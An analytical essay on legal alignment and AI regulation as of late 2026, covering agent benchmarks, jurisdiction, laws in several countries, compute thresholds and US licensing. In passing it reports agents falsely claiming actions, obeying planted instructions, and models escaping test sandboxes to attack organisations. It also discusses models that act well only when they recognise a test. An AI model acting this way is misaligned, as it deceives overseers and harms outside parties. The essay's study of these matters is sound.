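The most recent results concern business rules more than law. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (October 2026) gave 19 current models access to ten simulated business products. Violations occurred in 918 of 2,304 answered runs, or 40%. The most common were making false claims about actions or records, following instructions that the researchers had planted, and sending sensitive data to the wrong people. A company whose employee did these things could face legal trouble, though the test does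 not cite a statute for each violation. Some models with few violations often failed at their tasks. Nova Pro was in the group with the fewest violations, but did its task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs.

| Test | Standard | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) | EU law in six areas | 7 | Legal actions in 38% to 55% of runs |
| *Copyright-Bench* (2026) | US copyright law | 11 | Copyrighted pictures in 28% to 49% of runs, averaged over all instructions |
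| *Era by Eon* (October 2026) | Rules of business conduct | 19 | Violations in 22% to 55% of answered runs |

The rows are not comparable, because the tasks and standards differ. *Copyright-Bench* used models released by December 2025, so newer agents may do better on it. However, the October results make it unlikely that the general problem has gone away.

These tests also differ in how much of an agent's work they cover. *EU-Agent-Bench* covers only the first set of actions after a request. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a test that covers the whole task, because an agent can break a rule while reaching a result that looks compliant. Its developers turn legal texts such as the GDPR into situations where obeying the rules makes the task harder. This is closer to the pressure employees face, and it would be a better guide to what an agent might do in a bank.

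### Three uses of law in designing AI

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on legal alignment, which it defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Its 17 authors come from law, philosophy and computer science. They include Seth Lazar, who had called in *Science* for a wider view of AI safety, and Stephen Casper, whose research agenda from Singapore excluded policy research.

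In the simplest form of this approach, developers would train an AI system to follow the rules that would apply to a person in its place. An agent that wrote advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, and one that built websites would check copyright notices. The law generally imposes these duties on people and companies and does not treat AI systems as legal actors, but developers can still train systems to meet them. Kolt and colleagues note that recent laws in California and New York refer to models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

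Some laws are hard to apply to AI models because many crimes depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear what intention means for a language model. Developers also have to decide how reliably a model must comply and where in the system to build in compliance. They could add legal texts to the training data, write legal duties into the document that describes how a model should behave, or install a filter that blocks illegal actions. These methods differ in cost and speed. For example, a bank can change an agent's instructions on the day a new lending law takes effect, but retraining the model would take much longer.

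Developers can also apply methods of legal interpretation to rules that are not laws. Suppose a bank instructs its lending model not to use an applicant's race. Neighbourhood turns out to predict default, largely because neighbourhoods are segregated. A textualist, who follows the plain meaning of the words, might allow the model to use neighbourhood because the instruction does not mention it. A purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, would probably forbid it. Judges have argued about such choices for centuries and have developed ways to make and justify them, including reasoning from earlier cases.

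AI developers face the same problem when they give models broad instructions such as "uphold fairness". Kolt and colleagues cite a recent study that used lawyers' rules of interpretation to reduce ambiguity in the principles that guide a model's training. The method makes the reasoning easier to check but does not guarantee agreement, because the textualist and the purposivist in the lending example both use accepted legal methods and reach opposite answers.

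The last approach bases the design of AI systems on legal structures. Agency law deals with people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees and estate agents. It limits what they may do without permission, sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, and determines when they may pass work to others. An AI agent that shopped for a mortgage could follow similar rules. It might compare offers freely but need the borrower's consent before signing anything. A duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, would forbid it from steering the borrower to a lender that paid the developer a commission.

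Kolt and colleagues argue that law has an advantage over the standards developers now use, which companies mostly write themselves. In a democracy, citizens can vote for legislators, comment on proposed rules and challenge them in court, but they have little say in what a company tells its model to value. This is a strong argument against leaving the choice to companies, but it applies only where people made the law legitimately. Even there, a company would still decide which laws to build into its model and how to interpret them, unless someone else had the power to check.

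The survey is mainly a research plan, and there is little evidence yet that legal alignment works. *Copyright-Bench* shows that a single instruction can greatly improve compliance with a simple rule, while *EU-Agent-Bench* shows that adding legal text may have almost no effect. Neither tests legal interpretation or the structures of agency law.

### One agent, two countries

To design an agent that obeys the law, developers need to know which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, such as the law of the country where the system runs, where its developer or user is, or where its actions affect people.

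Suppose an American company builds an agent and runs it on servers in California. A consultant in Shanghai asks the agent to write a newsletter arguing that a Chinese government programme has wasted public money, and to email it to subscribers in Chicago.

| Basis for choosing the law | Country | What the agent would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the servers | United States | Write and send the newsletter |
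| Location of the developer | United States | Write and send the newsletter |
| Location of the user | China | Refuse, if the newsletter counts as damaging state interests |
| Location of the people affected | United States for the subscribers, China for the officials | Unclear |

Each choice has a drawback. If the developer's location determines which laws apply, a few countries with large AI companies will set the rules for everyone else's agents. A company could also move its servers to a country with weak laws. Using the user's location seems fairer, but users can hide it, and the consultant may have reasons to. Using the location of the people affected fits the purpose of most laws best, but an agent often can't determine who will read an email after the first recipient forwards it.

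If a developer told the agent to obey both countries' laws, it would refuse to write the newsletter. Refusing would break neither country's rules, because American law permits the newsletter but does not require the agent to write it. Readers in Chicago would lose a newsletter that their own law allows, because of a rule they had no part in making. Each country added to the list would further limit what the agent could do.

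The same approach works much better for a loan. If one country requires a lender to give specific reasons for a denial and another requires a person to review it, an agent can give reasons and send the case to a loan officer. The applicant then gets more protection than either country's law would provide alone. But an agent can't comply with both laws when one requires what the other forbids, as would happen if one country required lenders to keep rejected applications for two years and the other required them to delete applications after one.

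Courts already have rules, known as conflict of laws, for deciding which country's law governs a dispute. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could apply these rules using location data, contracts that name a governing law, and databases of each country's laws. They also ask who should have the final say, such as legislators, courts, developers or users. They want researchers to test whether agents can identify the right law. *Copyright-Bench* and *EU-Agent-Bench* don't test this, because their designers chose the jurisdiction in advance.

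### Unjust laws and missing laws

Even when an agent has identified the right law, obeying it may be wrong. Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. If a government ordered banks to deny loans to an ethnic minority, an aligned lending model would have to disobey.

They are less certain about laws that are unfair but not monstrous, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority that lacks the political power to change it. An agent that always obeyed would help apply such laws more efficiently, but if it chose which laws to follow, it would be making a decision that belongs to voters and courts, and the company that trained it would gain quiet power over the law. One possible answer is to have AI systems follow international human rights where domestic law violates them. Under that rule, an agent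 might send the newsletter because people have a right to free expression.

This answer weakens the original case for legal alignment. Law was attractive mainly because it came from a legitimate public process, so developers would not have to impose their own values. Once they must decide when a law violates human rights, they are making moral and political judgements again. Governments also interpret those rights very differently, so a developer would have to choose an interpretation.

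Often no law applies, because much of private life is unregulated. A chatbot can flatter users or encourage dependence without doing anything illegal. Legislators also wrote most laws for people, who act slowly and usually one at a time. Kolt and colleagues point out that an action may be harmless when a person takes it but harmful when AI systems take it at far greater speed or scale. Their example is many agents learning to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. An agent could also obey the exact words of a rule while defeating its purpose, as some lawyers do for their clients.

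An AI system that always obeys the law can also cause harm. Societies tolerate some minor violations, and courts may excuse a driver who speeds to reach a hospital. A self-driving car that never exceeded the limit could reach the hospital vital minutes later.

For these reasons, Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient. It is plainly not sufficient, but calling it necessary is too strong if that covers every law, because they accept that a well-aligned system would break some. It would be more accurate to call compliance a default that developers should need a very good reason to override. That standard is still useful because many of the violations in the tests of agents involved no moral dilemma. An agent that opened the copyright notice before using a picture would have avoided nearly half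 of the violations that Hui and colleagues examined.

### Law as an input to technical research

Legal alignment complicates the view that AI safety covers engineering and leaves law to others. Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal alignment, which changes how AI systems behave, from regulation, which places duties on the people and companies that build or use them. Someone could accept legal alignment as AI safety and still think the study of regulation belongs elsewhere.

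The technical part already depends on legal knowledge. Every result in *Copyright-Bench* depends on a judgement about which pictures a company may use under American law, and two of its three authors work in law schools. For *EU-Agent-Bench*, someone had to find the article of law that made each action illegal. An engineer without legal help could have built the software for either test but could not have marked the answers.

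This shows that law can be an input to technical AI safety, but a field can use knowledge from another discipline without making that discipline part of the field. A team testing a medical chatbot needs doctors, for example, but that doesn't make cardiology part of AI safety. Similarly, a study of how models interpret copyright law belongs in the field on almost any view of which means count as AI safety, while a history of copyright law does not. Research on whether to regulate AI companies would need a separate argument for inclusion, such as the harm reduction argument.

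A strictly technical definition would also include only part of legal alignment. Kolt and colleagues divide the practical work into tests, technical changes and institutional frameworks. They address the tests and technical changes mainly to technical researchers, and the frameworks mainly to people who study governance and law. ETO's definition would probably include *Copyright-Bench*, because that test measures how AI systems behave. It would be less likely to include a proposal to make every developer run such a test and publish the results, even if the same people wrote both.

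Whether this work counts as AI safety also depends on which harms are included. Hui and colleagues say that *Copyright-Bench* measures "legal harm", unlike safety tests that deal with physical, psychological or social harm. Someone who limits AI safety to catastrophes would exclude it for that reason, although its methods are as technical as those of any test for biological weapons. Under the harm-reduction definition, its inclusion would depend on the researchers' aim. Protecting photographers from infringement would count, and so would protecting a company from costly mistakes by its own agent, if a lawsuit is a harm. A test meant only to help a company sell more agents would not count.

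In practice, the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Outside researchers often can't see which laws a developer has tried to build into a model, because companies don't have to publish all of the instructions and training documents that shape its behaviour. Kolt and colleagues want researchers to have a right to examine these materials, with trade secrets removed. Companies could grant access voluntarily, but making it a right would require a law.

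## What regulation in force has changed in safety practice

By December 2026, developers of general-purpose AI had binding duties in the EU, China, South Korea and California, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws clearly depend on technical work, since regulators need engineers to explain which models are dangerous and how to test them. The laws' effect on what engineers do is harder to show, because the largest companies were publishing safety plans before any law required them.

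### What four sets of laws require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

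These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

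The AI Act also covers the unfair loan, because it classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. A bank's supplier would have to check its training data for bias and design the system so that a person can oversee it. But the EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by Gao (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market supervision. For now, a European applicant would have to rely on data protection law and older anti-discrimination laws.

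California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model before release and tell the state about certain serious incidents. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a limit on risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach a way of generating evidence in *Trust but Verify* (2026), because companies design their own precautions and officials have some means of checking them.

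New York's RAISE Act follows the same model but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

China regulates model outputs more directly. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. A 2024 technical document, which later became a national standard, sets out the tests. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The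 tests cover risks ranging from discrimination and privacy violations to undermining "socialist core values".

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for accidents. The act also classes AI that screens loan applications as high-impact and requires explanations and human oversight for it. The government promised at least a year without fines, so there is little enforcement to study.

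| Law | Applies from | What developers must mainly do | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
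| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Test and register public services | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Manage risks and monitor for accidents | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |

China's rules probably have the clearest effect on how models behave, since a company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without going through the process they require. They are also the only rules in the table backed by a numerical pass mark for a model's answers. But Chinese internet companies filtered political content long before they built chatbots, so not every refusal results from the 2023 rules.

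### When agents escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Loss of control was largely hypothetical when legislators wrote the laws, and these incidents showed how well the laws fitted real cases.

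*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California did not consider the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody died, serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the incidents listed in the act involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

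The act's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, the earlier bill he vetoed in 2024. It would have required reports when a model acted without a user's request in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and the breach might have qualified. A company's engineers would treat such an escape as a warning even if it hurt nobody, as airlines do with near misses. If a law requires reports only when people are hurt or killed, it leaves out most of the incidents they could learn from.

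The EU had broader powers but heard about the breach late. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked developers of the most capable models extra questions about their duties to evaluate and reduce risk. Mätzler, who represents developers before the Office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

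Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and used its legal powers to ask for more. It asked about outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

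AI safety researchers had worked on that last technical question for years. The legal power made the companies answer it to someone outside the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies at the start of December, and that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

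The Commission may not have a case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters that the act might therefore not cover them. People familiar with the investigation suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The exemption made sense if a model in a laboratory could hurt nobody outside it, but engineers who worked on containment could have warned the drafters that this assumption might be wrong.

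The incidents are therefore good evidence that the laws depend on technical knowledge, but weaker evidence that the laws improved containment. Both companies had strong reasons of their own to prevent another escape, since attacking its customers' suppliers embarrasses an AI developer. So far, the EU's main achievement has been to obtain information the companies had not volunteered. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, concluded from the incidents that voluntary company reports were not enough and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate.

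### What companies were already doing

In 2023, companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are their plans to test for serious dangers and respond to them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" these frameworks as best practice, but that the developers' reporting was uneven.

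The number of companies with a framework is poor evidence that regulation works. A law could still make a reluctant company publish a framework, stop a company from quietly dropping one, or attach a penalty to a broken promise. Bengio and colleagues thought in February 2026 that it was too early to assess the new laws. The best study since then has found little sign of improvement on the one point it measured.

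*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, using every public version Zhu could retrieve. It identifies changes to what a company had promised, such as a different threshold for action or "may" in place of "must", and checks whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each one. Eight of the twelve comparisons had such an account. Of the 392 changes in those eight, the accounts omitted 30% and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed.

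Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a danger threshold partly by whether AI could double the pace of progress in AI research. The new version removed that figure, and the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Without a number, the threshold is harder for outsiders to check.

Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% if 173 new commitments are counted as changes too, but a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one. In their accounts of the changes, companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

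California and the EU both have rules about revisions to AI companies' safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code asks for a changelog and gives the company five business days to send the update to the AI Office. If these rules worked well, companies should have become more open in 2026.

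| Date of revised framework | Material changes | Not clearly identified by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | 153 | 60% |
| After 1 January 2026 | 239 | 67% |

Openness did not improve, but the table can't show that the law failed because it covers only three revisions before the date and five after, from different companies that were changing different things. Language models also did most of Zhu's first coding and all of the checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models were all versions of Claude, and some of the documents came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The models often disagreed about whether an account was clear or only partly clear, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

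Zhu's explanation for the pattern is more useful than the comparison of dates. A company can explain why it changed its framework without listing the changes. He proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. He does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined.

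Some documents appear to exist because of the law. In December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Its promise to justify material changes within 30 days repeats SB 53 almost word for word. Anthropic also moved some of its commitments on security audits into this document, so the law seems to have made a few voluntary promises enforceable by the state. Published documents can't show whether anyone at Anthropic ran a different test as a result.

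Critics of regulation plausibly worry that compliance takes skilled people away from safety research. Mätzler's list of what developers should have prepared for the AI Office includes checking their legal status, drafting documentation, appointing a representative and either signing the code or finding another way to comply. Much of that is work for lawyers, but engineers have to supply the facts. Outsiders can't measure how much research time this takes, because companies don't publish how many hours their safety researchers spend on compliance. Some of those hours are also safety research, as when an engineer tests a model for the AI Office and finds a dangerous flaw.

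### Counting to 10^26

Several of these laws treat a model as dangerous enough to regulate if its training used more than a set amount of computation. This threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but can't test what the model can do until it exists. However, the threshold only works if computation is a good guide to danger and everybody counts it the same way.

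Engineers use a simple rule to estimate the computation in a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the rule counts only those. For a model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

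Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score. They may also use synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The two main legal definitions treat these stages a little differently.

| Stage of the imaginary model | Operations | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
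| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Producing synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Total | | 11 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25, without synthetic data |
| Threshold | | 10^25 | 10^26, or 10 × 10^25 |

The model is far above the EU's threshold but just below California's threshold of 10^26, unless California decides to count the synthetic data. New York and South Korea use the same number as California, though South Korea adds other criteria. China's registration rules have no compute threshold and depend on whether a company offers the service to the public.

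In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that raised a practical problem for these laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

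Anthropic would probably not escape SB 53 altogether. A reply to the same post points out that Kaplan wrote "most" and suggests that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. If even one model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to publish a framework, but it would not have to publish the act's report on each model below the threshold, however capable. Another company that built equally capable models and never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the act. A company that crossed it with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

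Compute thresholds also become a less reliable measure of ability as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. California's law would no longer cover a model trained to that level with so little computation, and the EU's would barely cover it.

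Some models are already below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. By the rule above, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since December 2024, needed only about 3.3 × 10^24 for its main training. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk. California's process is slower, because the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general make rules about the definitions directly.

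Kaplan was writing about a possible replacement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than computation does because it reflects better methods. But it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to deal with this and other drawbacks. Legislators can choose how cautious to be, but they need this kind of research to work out which number to regulate.

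### Technical AI governance

Anthropic produced its figures itself, and an official who doubted them would have no easy way to check them. Developing one would be an example of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show officials where they need to act, help them compare options, and make rules easier to enforce or obey.

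Reuel and colleagues sort the problems by task and target. Officials and auditors may need to assess data, computing hardware, models or systems already in use, gain access to them, verify claims about them or keep them secure. One such problem is verifying how much computation went into a model. Another is giving an auditor enough access to a bank's lending model to measure bias without revealing customers' records or the model's parameters.

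Much of this work doesn't make any model safer by itself. Even a perfect meter for training computation wouldn't change the models it measured. That might count against it under ETO's reasoning, which favours research that deals directly with how to build and deploy systems. But building the meter requires technical knowledge of chips and software that few law schools could teach. A definition of AI safety based on methods would probably include the meter, while one that requires a direct effect on the system might not. The harm-reduction definition includes it if the meter's makers want to prevent harm.

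The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes free software that assembles a set of technical tests for each system. Its developers drew 11 requirements from two articles of the act and conversations with the authorities, then designed the software to meet them. In an early pilot, they observed an improvement in the system under test. One pilot by the tool's own developers is weak evidence, but it is a rare case in which one can trace the steps from a legal text to a better system.

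Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Such disclosures would help show whether compliance takes computing power away from research.

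*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. But an auditor can only report what the available tests can detect. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) states this difficulty in its title. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only during it, observing its behaviour won't prove that it is safe. Developers couldn't comply with a law requiring such proof until researchers found another method.

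### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the order explicitly says it does not create a licensing scheme. It added that the president could lawfully create one only under an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

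The administration had other legal powers, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was by then also waiting for government approval.

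In October 2026, Lawfare, another legal publication, used the same phrase in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The description seems fair, because a company that expects the government to block unapproved models will wait for approval, whether or not any law requires it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration completed its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it.

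These measures changed what companies did faster than any of the laws in the table, since two leading models disappeared from the market within days of release. But there is little public evidence that they made a model safer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and voiced one commentator's suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of Claude. Even if the government acted in good faith, the lack of published criteria is a problem, because engineers can't make a model meet a standard they haven't seen. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company knows what it must publish, but the act gives the state no power to stop a release.

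On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to audit against. Most of the six already had safety staff, so the number of safety teams in January would be a poor measure of what the accord achieved.

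### Who should write the rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace such arrangements with law. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that did much to define AI safety as a technical field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now writes that the size of the risk depends both on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it". He thinks it matters both how carefully a company trains a model and whether anyone can require the company to hold it back.

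Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Almost all of these measures depend on technical research. The evaluators need reliable tests, and applying the waiting period requires a way to decide when one model is much stronger than another, whether by computation, loss or measured ability.

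Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can gain from strict rules because they can afford lawyers and testers that smaller rivals can't. Anthropic is one of the companies best placed to comply with such rules, so the suspicion is reasonable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals were poorly received outside the company.

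The objection is about who would benefit from the rules, and it leaves open whether they would prevent harm. A rule can favor large companies and still prevent harm, as when a large food company supports hygiene standards that its smaller competitors find expensive. Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage through measures such as a revenue threshold like California's, though a small company with a dangerous model would then face lighter duties. A waiting period would be hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

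Anthropic's record offers some support for binding rules. When it made the largest revision to its safety framework, it explained at length why it was loosening its voluntary commitments. A company that restrains itself alone can fall behind its rivals, and a law that binds all of them removes that reason for loosening a commitment. This supports having some mandatory rules, though not Amodei's in particular, and it depends on officials being able to check that every company complies.

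Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The president could still veto it.
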